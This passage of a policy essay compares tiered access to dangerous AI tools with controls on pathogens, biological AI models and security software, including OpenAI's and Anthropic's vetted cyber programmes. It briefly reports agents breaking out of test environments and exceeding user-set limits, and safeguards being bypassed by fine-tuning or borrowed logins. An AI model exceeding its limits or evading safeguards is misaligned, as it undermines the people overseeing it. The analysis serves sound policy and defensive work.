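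In April 2025, NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its restricted data. A researcher who has carefully followed the rules can therefore still lose access because of a government's foreign policy.

### Registering people who handle pathogens

When US officials failed to arrange access to two flu papers, they already controlled access to the virus itself. H5N1 was a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that researchers may handle only after the government has vetted them and inspected their laboratories. The Congressional Research Service suggested this system as a possible model for controlling sensitive information. Harris lists Britain, Canada, Denmark and Israel among the other countries that vet people who want access to dangerous pathogens.

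Registration gives the authorities a national count of accidents, though it does not prevent them. In 2015 laboratories reported 201 possible releases of select agents, 199 of which might have exposed workers, and 908 workers received medical assessments or other health services. Nobody fell ill, and no agent spread outside a laboratory. Approved evaluators of AI models have had accidents too. AI companies could require everyone in the research and partner tiers to report incidents to a common body, which would give that body some basis for tightening or loosening the rules.

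### From a list of pathogens to a ban on funding

A second set of US rules governs experiments rather than samples. A policy issued in March 2012 required federal agencies to look for risky work among the projects they funded. They reviewed a project if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Agencies could then change the experiment, ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers, classify the work or stop funding it.

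The 2012 policy left gaps. In 2001, researchers working on pest control altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, so that vaccination no longer protected mice. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the policy would have caught this experiment, since mousepox was not on its list and nobody had foreseen the result. The policy also covered only government-sponsored work, and in 2009 the federal government paid for about 53% of basic research in the United States.

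In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Fourteen months later, on 20 July 2026, the government approved the policy that carries out this order, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). The policy replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and bans funding for certain research abroad.

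The new policy takes a risk-based approach centred on what research might lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), and no longer depends on a short list of pathogens. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists outcomes that closely resemble the effects in the 2012 policy but now apply to any biological agent. The proposed tiers for AI tools are based on a tool's type, so they share the old list's weakness in covering unexpected risks. A rule based on outcomes covers these risks better, but two reviewers are more likely to disagree about a likely outcome than about whether a name is on a list.

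The change also left researchers waiting. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up an independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous, some under notices from May and June 2025, were to stay on hold until then. As with the flu papers, the government imposed the restriction before it had a way to decide who could continue. An AI company that moved a public tool into a research tier could also leave its users waiting if it closed the download before it could process applications.

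The government now makes its main decision before an experiment begins, when there is no sensitive result to restrict. AI laboratories could also decide how to release a tool before building it. The mousepox case suggests that they would sometimes be wrong, so they would need to review the decision once they had results.

### How open are AI tools for biology?

Biologists use specialised AI models to design proteins, predict the effects of mutations and develop vaccines. Some of these models could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Google DeepMind offers its AlphaProteo model only to selected researchers, but many developers release theirs openly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, 61.5% of those were fully open source, and only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard.

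The first two figures come from the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found 1,107 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* puts 13 of the 57 in the index's "Red" category, for high concern, and another 15 in "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case. The 23% figure is 13 of the 57 tools, and the 61.5% figure for open dangerous tools is eight of those 13. Because the researchers picked the most advanced tools, these percentages don't represent all 1,107.

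*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the index also showed no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and its accessibility. With only 57 tools, a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed. But if developers had consistently restricted the most dangerous tools, a correlation would probably have appeared.

The figure of 3% of 375 models having safeguards probably comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported a similar but not identical figure, with safeguards in fewer than 3% of "over 360" models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* has since covered 1,196 models released from September 2024 onwards.

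| Group of models in the newer survey | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 | 3.2% |
| Leading general-purpose language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The average combines two very different groups. Nearly all the leading language models have safeguards, but only about 17 of the more specialised models do. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers, then manually checked every entry that reported a safeguard, so the survey may have missed some safeguards but is unlikely to include many false ones.

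A model without a safeguard is not necessarily dangerous, and a model with one is not necessarily safe. Many of the surveyed models may have little potential for misuse, and Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards worked. It warns that when a developer leaves dangerous sequences out of the training data but releases the weights, someone can restore the missing ability with further training. (Anthropic's removable knowledge modules are an attempt to make that harder.)

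Epoch AI uses tiers for its own data. Anyone can download the database, but the information about safeguards is available only on request, to people with a legitimate interest. An attacker could otherwise use that information to look for capable models without safeguards.

### Restricting data instead of tools

Some proposals would restrict the data used to build biological models, much as AI safety researchers have restricted malware samples while publishing their scanner. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Guerra, of the research organisation RAND, suggests tiers that would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Companies already keep much of their biological data private, so the restrictions would mainly affect universities and research institutes. Axios also points out that restrictions could slow scientific progress.

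Restricting data may work better than restricting computing power, because Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does. It would also help developers who leave dangerous sequences out of training, because anyone trying to restore the missing ability would have to find those sequences. But much of the data is already public. Of the 1,009 models with known training data, 38 used GISAID, a collection of flu and coronavirus sequences, and 46% of all the surveyed models share their training data. A new access tier could protect future datasets, but people would still have their copies of existing ones.

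AI may weaken these restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, warns that general-purpose AI systems may increasingly be able to imitate restricted biological tools using public papers, data and software. They may also help users restore abilities that developers removed. If so, more would-be misusers will have a substitute each year, and a restriction that is worthwhile today may stop being worthwhile. Restricting a circuit-localisation tool may likewise become less useful if an AI agent could rebuild the tool from a published paper.

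### Where the comparison breaks down

Pathogen samples are easier to control than AI models because they are physical. An inspector can visit the laboratory that stores them, check its locks and compare its stocks with its records. Nobody can inspect every computer that might hold a copy of a model, and the model's owner may never notice a theft because copying leaves the original in place. Control of samples is still imperfect, since microbes multiply and scientists can now build some viruses from their genetic sequences, but this takes a laboratory and some skill.

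The flu papers are a better comparison for an open-weight model or a published tool, because these can also be copied freely. A hosted model is more like a registered laboratory, because one organisation controls it. Its operator can also give outsiders only measurements. The US government could not have done this with the flu papers, because anyone who needed the methods had to read them.

Biology also has a second point of control, because someone who has designed a dangerous agent still has to make it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, treats manufacturing as a separate layer of risk from models and data. In June 2026 scientists and technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require checks and records for online orders of synthetic DNA. The US policy of July 2026 also concentrates on the physical stage. It generally permits purely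 computational research, even to design new biological agents, but applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous one, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

If someone used an AI model with weakened refusals to plan a biological attack, checks on DNA orders would still be in place, so the restriction on the tool would not have to stop every such person by itself. But someone who uses the same model for fraud or harassment doesn't need a laboratory or a DNA order, so those checks would not stop them.

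## What does computer security show about tiered access?

Security software resembles AI safety tools more closely than pathogens do because, like them, it is easy to copy. Security companies have long run public malware scanners, sold attack software to vetted buyers and told chosen partners about flaws before anyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began verifying customers' identities before letting them use AI models for advanced security work.

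### VirusTotal

VirusTotal, which Google owns, offers detection to the public but restricts access to the data it collects. Anyone can upload a file for free and see whether dozens of antivirus programs flag it as malicious. Only paying customers can search the archive in depth and download other people's files.

Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) reports that researcher Brandon Dixon caught several large hacking groups, two of them linked to states, altering malware until the tool's scanners stopped flagging it. Some attackers also resubmitted old malware to make it usable again.

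But every upload to VirusTotal left a record. According to Softpedia's *Using info from the service, threat actors can be identified, researcher finds* (2014), Dixon spent about five years following certain uploaders through the paid service, using its search functions and metadata to connect files to particular groups and identify targets. A series of near-identical files that fewer and fewer scanners flag looks very different from an office worker's single attachment, so attackers who tested on VirusTotal were showing defenders early versions of their attacks. Much of VirusTotal's protection comes from this record, whereas Google's SynthID detector relies on a small daily quota to slow evaders down.

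The record is less useful once attackers know that someone is reading it. According to a Wired article reposted on MalwareTips, one group, Comment Crew, began using a different internet address for each submission, perhaps because it suspected surveillance. Dixon had put off publishing for fear of prompting such changes. He also couldn't tell how many attackers avoided VirusTotal and tested on private scanners instead, so the groups he caught may have been the careless ones.

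The archive can also help attackers. Cylab's *VirusTotal, what is it and what is it good for?* warns that attackers may watch for their own tools to appear there, which tells them that a victim has found the attack. A public scanner for AI models could cause the same problem if it listed every submitted model, because someone who had planted a backdoor would know when to start hiding the evidence. The operator could show results only to the person who submitted the model, but then other users of that model would not learn about the backdoor.

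### Cobalt Strike and Metasploit

Cobalt Strike is software that imitates an intruder so that a company's security team can practise against a realistic attack. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* recounts that it dates from 2012 and that the security firm Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra vets buyers before selling them a licence, so this is roughly a paid research tier. Criminals still got the software by downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces.

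Many of these were "cracked" copies of old versions of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft says attackers used one in 2021 against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. It also estimates that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. That figure counts attempts, and without Cobalt Strike some of the attackers would presumably have used other software.

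In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about threats, acted together against the cracked copies. On 31 March a federal court in New York allowed them to seize domain names and take down servers hosting the copies, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023). About two years later, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80% and that the partners had seized over 200 malicious domains. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that attackers' "dwell time" in the United States had fallen to less than a week, and credits automated takedown notices sent to hosting companies.

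These figures come from the company that sells Cobalt Strike and cover only the copies investigators could see. Criminals may have hidden their copies better or switched to other tools, in which case attacks may have fallen by much less than 80%. Still, a large fall is plausible because Cobalt Strike is unusually easy to trace. An attacker's copy has to exchange messages with the computers it controls, so it normally needs a server on the internet, and investigators can search for such servers.

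Metasploit does much the same work, but access to it is unrestricted. H. D. Moore released it in 2003, the security firm Rapid7 has owned it since 2009, and its core is still free and open source. Students learn on it, and antivirus companies can read its code and write protections against it, but criminals can use it too.

Nobody seems to have published comparable counts of how often criminals use Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, so it is unclear whether Fortra's vetting reduced misuse. But criminals pirated Cobalt Strike when they could have legally downloaded Metasploit for free, so they evidently didn't consider Metasploit an equal substitute. The break-even calculation for restricting a tool should therefore count misusers as having a substitute only if that substitute is about as good as the restricted tool.

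Because Fortra sold licences, it could also go to court over unlicensed copies, whereas Metasploit's licence lets anyone copy the software. But the lawsuit would have achieved little without servers to seize, and someone who misuses a library such as CircuitKIT doesn't need to run a server.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security updates on one Tuesday each month. Attackers can compare the updated software with the old version to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of the flaws in advance, so their products can block such attacks from the first day.

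Under Microsoft's rules for the programme, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that protect Microsoft's customers and write its own protections. It must also disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties. Makers of attack tools, including penetration-testing software, can't join. Read literally, this rule would exclude Fortra, Microsoft's ally in court. Members must report which flaws they covered 30 days after each release, and those that contribute too little face suspension.

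The programme has leaked at least once. In March 2012, code that exploited a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the update that fixed it. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised his own data in the code. That May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped attackers break into SharePoint, its document-sharing software for organisations. A researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May. Attackers were exploiting it by 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, and Microsoft linked the attacks to three groups based in China. According to a timeline on the website Breached Company, whose reliability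 is hard to judge, Microsoft notified MAPP members on 3 and 7 July and released its first patches on 8 July.

The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, since the attackers could have found the flaw themselves. A leak also isn't needed to explain all the later damage. The first patches were incomplete, and according to the same timeline, Microsoft didn't release complete ones until 21 July. In the two weeks between, any skilled attacker could study the first patches and look for a way around them.

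Microsoft changed the rules that July without publicly settling the question. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the limits applied in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which would include China (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Companies there now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

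MAPP had typically given members two weeks' notice, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. Under the current rules, members with a legal duty to disclose flaws get six hours, other new members get 24 hours, and experienced ones get five days. Microsoft also invites a few trusted companies to help test the guidance.

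Giving Chinese companies only six hours' notice of Microsoft flaws may keep China's government from learning about them early through a reporting law. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to a government ministry within 48 hours. If a company with two weeks' notice reported a Microsoft flaw on that schedule, the ministry would know about it 12 days before the update. With six hours' notice, a company that used the full 48 hours would be reporting a flaw that was already public. However, an honest Chinese antivirus company now has six hours to write protections, while a competitor elsewhere may have five days, and the Chinese company's customers bear the risk.

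Microsoft's restriction has an advantage over most of the others because it ends automatically. Each flaw becomes public on the day of the update, so members have to keep it secret for only a few days.

### The Wassenaar controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, on which weapons and dual-use technologies need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The term covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or alter data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

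The controls covered the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The control on technical knowledge alarmed security researchers, because a good report of a flaw often explains how to exploit it. A researcher who sent such a report to a software maker in another country might need a licence first, which could take weeks while the flaw remained unfixed.

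The rules also exempted anything already public, so researchers could post an attack publicly without a licence but might need one to privately warn the company that could fix the flaw. Export law had applied to the bird-flu researchers in much the same way.

In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the controls, then withdrew it for revision after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them critical. The same year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal complications. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws to manufacturers, and the SharePoint flaw of 2025 was revealed at one.

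In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software to focus on products that command and control intrusion software. US rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The drafters had defined the controlled technology by its function, but attackers and defenders used it in the same ways. The remedy was to add the user's purpose to the definition. Purpose is harder for officials to check than function, but including it protects legitimate work.

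### OpenAI's Daybreak

The newest tiers control access to AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests to do this. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version still supports defensive tasks.

OpenAI began vetting security users in February 2026 and by April was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). The scheme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research.

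OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. A paid contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users may not resell their access, pass it to customers or test systems without permission. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to businesses, with a few exceptions.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
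|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

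A user who passes the same identity check therefore gets less access as the model becomes more capable. This would be a sensible rule for intervention tools too.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, trained for such work, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the separate programs that screen requests, so almost all the refusals in this test must have come from the model's own training, and OpenAI had to make a different model to get rid of them.

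The test, which OpenAI wrote, measures a model's willingness to comply, not its skill. One of OpenAI's skill tests gives a model up to 300 steps to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack, and the ordinary model with Blue access did best on it. The specialised model's main advantage there would be that it agrees to more requests. People want the same thing from the thousands of modified open-weight models on Hugging Face.

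In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and rated it "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model helped OpenAI write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A thief with this model could do far more damage than one with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, which doesn't discover new flaws by itself. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests only from networks the customer has registered.

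OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the limits its user sets, because agents had broken out of test environments even when their users were honest. OpenAI reports that, without special safety instructions, the model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even at the lower rate, a customer who runs a million tasks could expect hundreds of violations.

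### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic started with about 50 organisations in April 2026 through its Project Glasswing programme, and in June announced access for about 150 across more than 15 countries, Tech Newsday reported in *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*.

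Anthropic has since added more ways to get access, and now has three levels for verified security professionals. Organisations that use its API or enterprise plan can apply for any level, while people on cheaper plans are eligible for the Defense Access level.

Fable's safeguards also affect people who have nothing to do with security. At launch, the filters on the previous version, *Claude Fable 5*, passed certain requests to an older, weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the requests would be harmless. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic launches advanced Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 models* reports that the newer filters produce 60% fewer false alarms, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws but not to write exploits.

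Identical weights make it possible to measure the side effects of the remaining filters. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, even though none of them involved cyber work. He adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was on the weaker fallback model. Some users had therefore been moved to a model that was easier to attack by a filter meant to prevent attacks.

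Monitoring also has a drawback. Anthropic made 30 days of data retention a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that it could detect new kinds of attack. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that this is awkward for regulated industries, which may be unable to let a supplier keep their data. In September Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on computers the customer controls.

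Government policy shut out other defenders. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order in June 2026 cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept access to a preview version. The order was presumably not aimed at an agency that protects European hospitals and power grids. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations.

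### Reported abuse

The clearest known breach of tiered access happened on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private Discord channel got in with the credentials of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

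OpenAI now requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with hardware security keys, small devices that the user must have at hand. The keys would stop many people who have stolen a password, but not a contractor who signs in and lets friends use the session.

As of December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of an admitted user deliberately attacking someone with one of these models. That is mildly encouraging, but the programmes are less than a year old, and the companies hold the logs that would reveal misuse. They have not published how many applicants they refused or how many accounts they closed.

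Some defenders think the access restrictions are too strict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that researchers with Blue access feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without refusals. The complaint is fair for tasks that such models can do well, because the restriction stops only the defender. It is weaker for tasks that only the most capable hosted models can do.

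### Piracy, leaks and overbroad rules

Piracy would be a serious problem for any intervention tool that users download, and harder to reverse than it was for Cobalt Strike. A stolen steering vector or edited model can run offline on a private computer, so investigators may have no server to find. On a hosted service, the main risk is a borrowed or stolen login, as with Mythos.

Leaks by partners matter more when a secret must be kept indefinitely. A developer that finds a weakness in a hosted model's refusals could follow Microsoft's example by telling partners first, then publishing details of the weakness after fixing it. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded will never receive the fix, so partners would have to keep the secret for as long as anyone uses the model. If each of 50 partners had an independent 1% chance of leaking in any year, the chance of at least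 one leak would be 39% in the first year and over 99% within ten years.

Of these failures, rules that restrict defenders are the most likely to recur with intervention tools, because researchers use ablation and steering to check their own findings. A law or contract that restricted "software for disabling a model's safeguards" would cover someone testing whether a circuit map is right, much as the 2013 controls covered someone reporting a flaw. Wassenaar's members took four years to agree on exemptions, but a laboratory could include similar ones in its first terms, for instance by allowing temporary changes made for measurement and protecting anyone who reports a weakness to the developer.
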